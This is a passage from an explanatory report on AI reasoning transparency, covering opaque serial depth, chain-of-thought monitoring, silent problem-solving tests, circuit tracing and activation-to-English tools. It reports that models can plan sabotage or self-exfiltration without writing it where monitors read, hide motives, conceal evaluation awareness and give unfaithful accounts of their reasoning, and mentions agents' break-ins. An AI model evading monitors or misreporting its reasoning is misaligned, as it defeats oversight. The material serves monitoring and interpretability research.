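The circuits must be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would make almost any function look shallow. Nobody can search all the permitted circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds.

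To get the opaque serial depth, one marks the points where the computation passes through something readable, normally a written token, and takes the longest path between them. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the bound is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, because the network reads the earlier tokens in parallel. A long prompt gives the model more to think about but hardly any more time to think before it writes.

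The 11,662 steps at maximum length are additions and multiplications of single numbers. One step that a person would recognise, such as looking up a tax rate, might use hundreds of them, so we can't infer from the bound how long a plan the network could form without writing it down.

### Designs that need not write

A recurrent network carries a set of activations from each token to the next, updating them at each step. If each update can't be computed until the previous one is finished, the chain of unwritten steps grows with the length of the text. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer in place of a token. Each of these "thoughts" passes through every layer, and the next one starts from the result. The toy transformer could reach 1,027 this way without writing 19 or 259.

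Brown-Cohen and colleagues give formulas for how depth grows in different designs. The table applies them to a network with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 10,000 tokens. It leaves out constant factors, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. The figure for latent reasoning assumes that all 10,000 thoughts pass through all 60 layers one after another.

| Design | Longest unwritten path | Relative size |
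|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | one pass through the layers | 1,600 |
| Recurrent network | along the whole text, then up through the layers | 131,000 |
| Latent chain of thought | one full pass for every thought | 16 million |
| Opaque memory kept between tasks | no limit, since earlier tasks may have added to it | unbounded |

All of this depends on which points count as readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought* offers two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at that point alone, and whether training pushed it to resemble human language. Neither test is precise, and whether a point counts as readable can greatly change the result. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times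 that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues try to remove that freedom. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They count a point as readable only if the model learned to produce the outputs there by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Every possible output must have acquired its meaning this way, which rules out vectors and newly invented tokens. Developers also must not retrain the model to treat the outputs as something else. That requirement excludes a latent reasoner that appears to think in English because it translates its activations into words and back.

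An auditor can apply these rules before training begins, from a description of the design and the training plan. However, the measure ignores ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the text unintelligible. A model could have a low depth and still write reasoning that nobody can follow, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside direct tests. They found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years and would probably keep growing slowly if developers only made standard transformers larger. A "full-bandwidth transformer", which carries vectors forward across its entire text, could increase depth greatly.

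### The argument from necessity

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring on the grounds that transformers need to write out long reasoning. They give two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its text. The model may tend to think out loud, a habit that further training could remove, or it may be unable to do the task without writing. If the most dangerous actions need long reasoning, a model planning one would have to write some of the plan where a monitor could read it.

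Their argument depends on three premises: long chains of successive steps must pass through the text, people can understand that text, and the worst actions require chains of that length.

The standard transformer's design guarantees the first premise, but only for chains that are "sufficiently long". Complexity theory gives some reason to think that planning requires such chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about choosing a series of actions when each one changes the situation for the next. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only logarithmically with problem size can solve this in general. But the result describes what happens as problems get larger, so it does not rule out a network with thousands of steps forming a modest plan in one pass.

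Korbak and colleagues base the second premise on pretraining, because a model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words roughly as people do. They acknowledge that the model could still come to give words private meanings. Evidence from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is mostly reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that the model's reasoning is generally understandable, although it writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases with unclear meanings. AISI based this finding on single exchanges, and had preliminary evidence that the text may become less legible later in a long task.

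The third premise is the least secure. Korbak and colleagues think it probably holds for sabotage or for a model copying its own weights to another computer, since both require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They say it is an open question whether the premise holds in general. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. The more reasoning a model can do in its activations, the fewer dangerous actions require it to write its reasoning down.

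Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that some of the reasoning will be visible. A model might write out the long part of a calculation but leave out its motive, as the invoice model leaves out its preference for familiar suppliers. Korbak and colleagues accept this and say that monitoring should add to other safety measures.

### Problems solved with no written work

The argument depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, so AISI measures this directly. It gives a model competition mathematics problems, allows no written working, and rates each problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. The model's time horizon is the difficulty at which it gets half the problems right.

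In AISI's September tests, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a wider study published on 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI concluded that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it.

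The December comparison is with the best earlier model and the September one is with Sol, which may be why the starting points differ. By either pair of figures, the horizon grew roughly seven- to ninefold. The exact increase is uncertain because AISI had limited time for the September tests and warned that contamination might have inflated the result. Some of the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data.

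Forty minutes is how long the problems take a student, not how long Astra thinks. A student spends much of that time on false starts and on writing things down, while a model that recognises the type of problem may go almost directly to the answer, as with the doubling formula. Competition problems are also unusually common in the text that models learn from. The result therefore does not show that Astra can silently do the equivalent of 40 minutes of planning for a fraud. Still, this is the only one of the measures based on what a model actually does with its opaque part, and a developer who relied on Sol's need to write could not assume that Astra has the same need.

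### What makes silent reasoning improve

In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI found that silent reasoning improves as the base model (the network at the end of pretraining) reaches a lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes improve it too.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its perplexity. A plausible reason for the connection is that much human writing states a result without showing the work. To predict "1,027" immediately after the doubling task, a model has to get the answer within one pass, so pretraining rewards any shortcut that makes this possible.

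draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence that the correlation between perplexity and silent ability is strong, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Correlation alone does not settle how much of the effect comes from better prediction, since models with lower perplexity are often larger and deeper as well. But if the connection is causal, developers face an awkward choice, because the ordinary way of making a base model better would also reduce its need to write. Avoiding recurrent designs would not be enough to prevent this.

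OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought.

The four measures respond differently to such changes:

| Change to a standard transformer | Weights | Serial depth between tokens | Bits returned to the first layer | Difficulty solved silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining of the same network | same | same | about 17 per token | rises |
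| Running each token through the layers twice | same | about doubles | 131,072 once within each token, then about 17 | can rise |
| Feeding back the final vector instead of a token | about the same | multiplies with each thought | 131,072 per thought | can rise, if the model learns to use it |

The first row matters most for anyone who wants to regulate by depth. In that row, more of the reasoning goes unwritten, even though nothing an engineer could read from the model's design has changed.

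### The dispute over Astra

The second row is close to what critics suspected OpenAI of doing. In the week of Astra's release on 3 September, The Information reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and might have made its thinking less transparent. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that OpenAI disputed the report. draganover describes Astra as "reportedly being a looped transformer", a network that sends activations through the same layers more than once before it writes a token.

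Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning is "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face", referring to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The comparison has some merit, because investigators of that break-in would have had less evidence if the agents had written less.

OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional and the thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. The last claim cannot be literally true, since every transformer does some of its thinking in its layers. OpenAI presumably meant that it had not added a new place where long reasoning could happen unseen.

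Some of the strongest concern came from inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's joint first author, had since joined its technical staff. In a post quoted by The Stack, he wrote that he was "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability" and that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the paper's authors, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. He also warned against a race into unmonitorability, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

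In a later statement quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, Pachocki said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra's unwritten paths are far shorter than those of the latent reasoners in the earlier table, which are thousands of times longer than a standard transformer's. But a factor of two is enough to run every token through the same layers twice, so the statement is compatible with a small amount of looping. Outsiders also cannot convert the figure into a number of steps, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model.

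The critics therefore have a stronger case that silent reasoning has increased than they do about the cause. Astra's silent time horizon is several times longer than Sol's. Depth has at most doubled since GPT-4, which seems too little to explain that jump, although nobody has shown that the difficulty of the problems a model can solve silently rises in proportion to its depth. Better pretraining could explain much of the jump, and contamination some of it. If pretraining is the main cause, OpenAI could be right that there is no hidden reasoning channel, and Von Arx's worry could still be justified.

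The 2025 paper recommended that developers publish measurements of monitorability and, if they adopted a design that made reasoning harder to read, document that decision in the system card. OpenAI did the first in Astra's system card, which states that monitorability has fallen and includes AISI's figures, but the card's section on data and training does not describe the architecture. According to Constantin, under the EU's code of practice, AI developers file their monitorability evaluations with the AI Office.

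## Tracing the computation inside the network

The invoice model's preference for familiar suppliers does not appear in its six lines, but it must be somewhere in the activations, because the arithmetic that produced "approve" used the supplier's name. A trace taken from the activations would not depend on what the model writes, so it could still be useful for a model like Astra that does more of its reasoning without writing it down. It also would not require a tester to think of varying the name, as a hint test does. But it is hard to reduce billions of multiplications to something a person can follow. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this called circuit tracing.

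### Features and the replacement model

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Each neuron adds up many incoming numbers and outputs one. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

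Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by training a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' output using different units, called features. The training also penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. A researcher labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. Typical labels are "Texas" and "say a capital".

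Substituting the transcoder for the neurons gives a replacement model, which is a fairly poor copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the best replacement for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. The two models gave the same most likely next token half the time.

### Building an attribution graph

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy by running the original model, measuring the difference between the transcoder's output and the neurons' output at each layer and token, and adding that difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their original values. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt. This exact match doesn't show that the explanation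 is good, because a transcoder with no features at all would match just as well, with the error terms supplying the neurons' entire output.

Once attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives input from a feature for "6 + 9" with an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 0.3, and an error term adds another 0.2. The total is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and we can explain about four-fifths of it.

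An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts of the graph with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

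The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model might reach the same numbers differently. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", alongside a more direct one. When they swapped the Texas features for California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Haiku therefore used the intermediate step, even though it never wrote "Texas".

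Researchers also found that the model Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme without writing the plan down. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the rhyming line. In a test on 25 other poems, inserting features for a different planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the planned words, so a graph that shows no plan is only weak evidence that the model had none.

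### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95. The attribution graph shows two main calculations happening in parallel. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95.

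The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this kind of intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose it receives g(x) from the first number and h(y) from the second, and is active when g(x) + h(y) is above zero. A detector for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so

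g(1) + h(4) > 0 and g(2) + h(3) > 0.

Adding these and rearranging the terms gives

[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the detector would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore can't detect sums in one step and has to recognise particular combinations first.

Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit calculation collapsed, but the approximate one was largely unaffected. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

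The "6 + 9" feature was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the publication year. The volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does.

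Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, and every step is valid, but the graph contains the same parallel calculations as before and no carrying. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations but learned to add by whatever method reduced its prediction errors.

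In the terms used for the invoice trace, Haiku's account is a valid justification but an unfaithful history of how it got the answer. But Haiku gave this account after answering. If it had first written out the sum in columns, it might have used the carried digit to get the answer, and truncating that working could test whether it did.

### What the graph leaves out

The examples Anthropic published are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the method's release for models with public weights, also describes the graphs as only partly revealing the steps a model takes.

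Part of the gap is measurable. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the variation in the neurons' output. For the 18-layer model, the figure was about 11.5%. For a trace, the size of the missing part matters less than its influence on the answer, and small gaps can accumulate along a path. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from error terms, and those features get 75% of theirs from the prompt and 25% from error terms. Then only 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement score. Their completeness score is a more lenient measure that averages the explained share of each node's input, with more weight for nodes that have more influence. It would be about 78% here.

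One real example scored 61% and 80%, so nearly two-fifths of the influence on that output began in error terms. For other prompts the graph is almost useless. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that was written with scrambled spelling, but the researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This would worry an auditor, because people who attack AI systems often use unusual inputs like this one.

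The method fixes the attention patterns without explaining them, and the error terms do not measure this gap. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to the option's label but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The same problem could affect the invoice model, which would probably use attention to compare the prices on the invoice and the purchase order. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, describes a way to add attention to the graphs. It calls this a significant improvement but says that many questions about attention remain open.

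The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's behavior may depend on a feature being switched off. Haiku has features for "can't answer" that other features suppress when a question mentions a familiar name. To find this mechanism, the researchers compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. They had to choose what to vary, as in a hint test, which removes some of the advantage of looking inside the model.

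Even the parts the graph includes may not match the original model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). But when the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the results were similar one layer later and diverged considerably after that. The case studies are also somewhat lenient tests, because the researchers usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

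Each graph explains only one token. An answer of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs, each of which can take a specialist considerable time to understand.

### Spotting mistakes from the shape of the graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) avoid much of that work by having a program read the graphs. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), was developed at Meta and predicts whether a step in a chain of thought is correct.

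The researchers trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and had the model solve problems in steps. They made an attribution graph for each step and reduced it to a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was right. For logical expressions and arithmetic, a program labeled each step as right or wrong. For GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, a larger language model labeled the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial portion of the labels.

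The table gives the probability that each method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The alternatives used the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its activations. The last column shows how many correct steps CRV would wrongly flag if set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Best alternative | CRV | Correct steps flagged |
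|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% |

CRV did better than every alternative on all three tasks, so the graphs contain information about errors. But CRV raises too many false alarms to be a practical checker. Only 0.2% of the logical steps were wrong. At that rate, CRV would catch 190 of the 200 errors in 100,000 steps, but it would also flag about 79,000 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues also say that CRV takes too much computation for practical use, and present it as a scientific instrument.

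The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on GSM8K, less than the best alternative. After training on GSM8K, it scored 45.8% on logical expressions, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic (90.5%) and GSM8K (70.6%), but fell to 65.2% on logical expressions. These graphs seem to contain no general sign of bad reasoning, or at least this method has not found one. A company would therefore need labelled mistakes from each kind of task, and these are hardest to get when answers are difficult to check.

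CRV can also help explain an error, which is its more distinctive contribution. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 instead of adding the 7 first. That multiplication is correct, so a program that only rechecked the arithmetic would accept it. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the problem to a single feature associated with multiplication that was unusually active. When they set it to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These repairs show that the graph can sometimes identify a cause as well as a correlation, but two cases are too few to show that this usually works.

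CRV would not help with the model that favours familiar suppliers. All six of its lines are correct, so a classifier trained to recognise incorrect steps would have nothing to flag.

### Translating activations into English

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activation in English, then rebuilds the activation from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build both parts from copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser writes the description, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation more accurate.

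As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly mark a description of it as right or wrong. This arrangement gets around that problem because a reconstruction can be scored automatically.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. On a benchmark that requires AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents that could use the autoencoder did better than those using other tools. Some of these agents succeeded even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

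However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. If the verbaliser adds a false detail that the reconstructor ignores, the score stays the same. The two copies also learn together, so they could come to use some words in a sense that human readers don't share. And because the verbaliser starts out as a language model, it is good at producing text that sounds like an explanation. Leahy made the same complaint about GPT-4.

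An accurate reconstruction can also miss what an auditor wants to know. For example, an activation might have two components, with a value of 10 for "this is an invoice" and 1 for "the supplier is familiar". If a description mentions only the invoice, the reconstructor might produce 10 and 0. The squared error is 1 out of a total of 10² + 1² = 101, so the reconstruction is about 99% accurate by this measure. But if the approval depended on the supplier being familiar, the description omits the reason for the decision.

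A tester could check a description by editing it. For example, they could change "familiar supplier" to "unknown supplier", have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and add the difference between them to the invoice model's own activation. If the approval rate fell, the description would have identified something that affects the decision. Šekrst and Geld point out that successfully rebuilding an activation from its description cannot show this.

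The Jacobian lens leaves less room for invention because it produces individual tokens instead of sentences. It measures how small changes in an intermediate layer would change the model's output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to convert activations into tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give noisy results. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate quantities a model used in its reasoning. The results are preliminary, and the method still has to filter out spurious tokens, so its output needs checking too.

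### Is a complete explanation worth pursuing?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a Google DeepMind team's turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and where interpretability has an advantage over other methods, and it measures progress by results on testable tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. Researchers can make progress on that kind of question without understanding the rest of the network.

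This is a sensible way to choose projects, partly because it is hard to know how close anyone is to a complete explanation. A transcoder's reconstruction error might fall from 20% to 10%, but nobody knows how small it must be to rule out a hidden motive in the part the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

Lindsey gives more urgent reasons for the change at Anthropic. Written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, and this often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey's team found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text has proved tractable. Some of Anthropic's production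 monitors now rely on tools that do this, although the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

These arguments are about priorities and do not show that a complete explanation is impossible. Results from circuit tracing give a better reason for pessimism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders reproduced the model more accurately, but their features were even more specific. If this continues, an explanation with smaller error terms will also have more pieces to understand.

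In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that the original neurons are mostly understandable. In his account, a neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated things usually began by responding to one and then extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two arbitrary meanings.

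Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The comparison is rough because the models and tools were different, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and whether weak activations are included.

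His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) give further evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which concludes that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely, and behave predictably. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), when they removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

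If these results hold up, they remove an important obstacle, because researchers could trace the original network instead of an imperfect replacement that introduces reconstruction error. But even if they knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out how the neurons produce an answer together. Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features involved in two-digit addition in their 18-layer model alone. In a network with a million neurons, an unexplained 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, which is more than enough to encode a preference about suppliers.

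testingthewaters raises a different concern. Interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tested, so it matters which texts researchers use when they describe a neuron. A small average increase in prediction error could also conceal a large one on rare inputs. The weak activations that seem dispensable in ordinary text might be the ones that matter when somebody scrambles the spelling of a request. And nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

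Cammarata has made the better case for attempting complete explanation again, but nobody has yet completely explained a large language model. Other researchers hope to make the task easier by training sparser models, or to turn partial explanations into proofs with explicit limits.

### How the methods meet the six conditions

| Condition | Circuit tracing | CRV | Natural language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
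| Authentic | Yes, if the activations come from the original run | Same, but its graphs describe a modified copy | Yes, under the same condition |
| Valid | Not tested | Predicted, with many false alarms | Not tested |
| Grounded | Shows which parts of the prompt mattered, not whether they were true | Not tested | Not tested |
| Faithful | Partly, and interventions can test it | Two errors corrected by intervention | Unknown without a separate test |
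| Complete | No, but error terms measure part of the gap | No | No, though reconstruction measures part of the gap |
| Legible | To specialists, after considerable work | The score is easy to read, but the graph is not | Yes, but the words may mislead |

Circuit tracing does best on faithfulness, the condition that written reasoning most often fails. Its error terms also measure some of what the trace leaves out, which partly addresses a problem with reasons written in English. Its main weakness is still legibility. Ameisen and colleagues first mistook the "6 + 9" feature for one that detected sums ending in 5, even though they could list every possible input for addition. They expected such mistakes to be much more common among features for vaguer concepts, such as the many shades of refusal.

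None of these methods gives an outsider an authentic record by itself. A customer who receives an attribution graph has to trust that the company made it from the right run, unless the company has committed to the activations cryptographically. An auditor with access to the model can test what a method suggests. If an autoencoder's description of the invoice model mentions a familiar supplier, the auditor can vary that detail in a hint test, and the result does not depend on trusting the description.

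## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof about it

An auditor who varies the supplier's name learns how the invoice model treats the invoices in the test. The company also wants a guarantee about untested invoices, for example that the model will wrongly approve no more than one in a thousand. That requires a proof about the network itself, because with proofs about single outputs, such as a Lean proof of a theorem, every new answer needs a new proof.

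### Running every input

The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the mistakes. This brute-force proof gives the exact error rate and requires no understanding of the network.

It fails because there are too many inputs. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the input has 20 positions, the number of possible inputs is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94.

A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36. Twenty tokens make about one sentence, and an invoice is longer. Excluding nonsensical inputs does not help enough, because a 100-token invoice with only ten plausible choices at each position would still have 10^100 versions.

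A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it needs a reason why the network handles them all correctly. An explanation of how the network works could supply that reason.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used a task called Max-of-K, in which a transformer reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. In the main experiment K was 4, so there were only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the researchers could compare their shorter proofs with brute force. Each transformer had one attention layer, no block of neurons and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

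The researchers first worked out how the models do the task. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and the layer copies whatever it attends to into the output. Given 12, 7, 30 and 5, a model puts nearly all its attention on 30 and so outputs 30.

They then looked for proofs of statements of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure higher than the true accuracy. Running that calculation on a particular network's weights gives b. The record of the calculation takes up almost all of the proof, so the researchers measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. Proofs range from showing that b = 0, which takes no calculation, to brute force, which gives the exact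 accuracy but takes an enormous number of operations.

They wrote 102 proof strategies between these extremes. One of them, the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that a model is right about the list 12, 7, 30, 5, one only needs to check simpler lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the list is. Shorter proofs avoid checking these combinations by assuming the worst about each part of the network separately.

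| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with further shortcuts for the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The last proof takes almost as much computation as the one above it because Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the part of the network that copies numbers.

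The savings are much larger for longer lists. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 10^21 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy. The researchers also tested their strategies on another 604 models with lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

They also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation is right. This count, another measure of the opaque part, falls from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the sub-cubic one, while the guaranteed accuracy falls from 99.9% to 95.3% and then 70.2%. Using more of the explanation made the proofs shorter but the guarantees weaker, because the explanation simplifies what the network does. Among proofs of the same kind, though,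 the guarantee was higher for models that matched the explanation more closely, and the researchers suggest using this relationship to grade explanations.

The 95.3% guarantee is an average over all inputs, so a model that met it could still fail on every input in some small group. The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, leaving the effect of rounding for future work. And this kind of proof needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for the largest of four numbers but not for a correctly approved invoice.

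### How small errors ruin a guarantee

The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of weights. The researchers separated the simple pattern they understood from a remainder that looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, the remainder changed the difference between any two scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the remainder would not normally cause 41 to score higher than 42.

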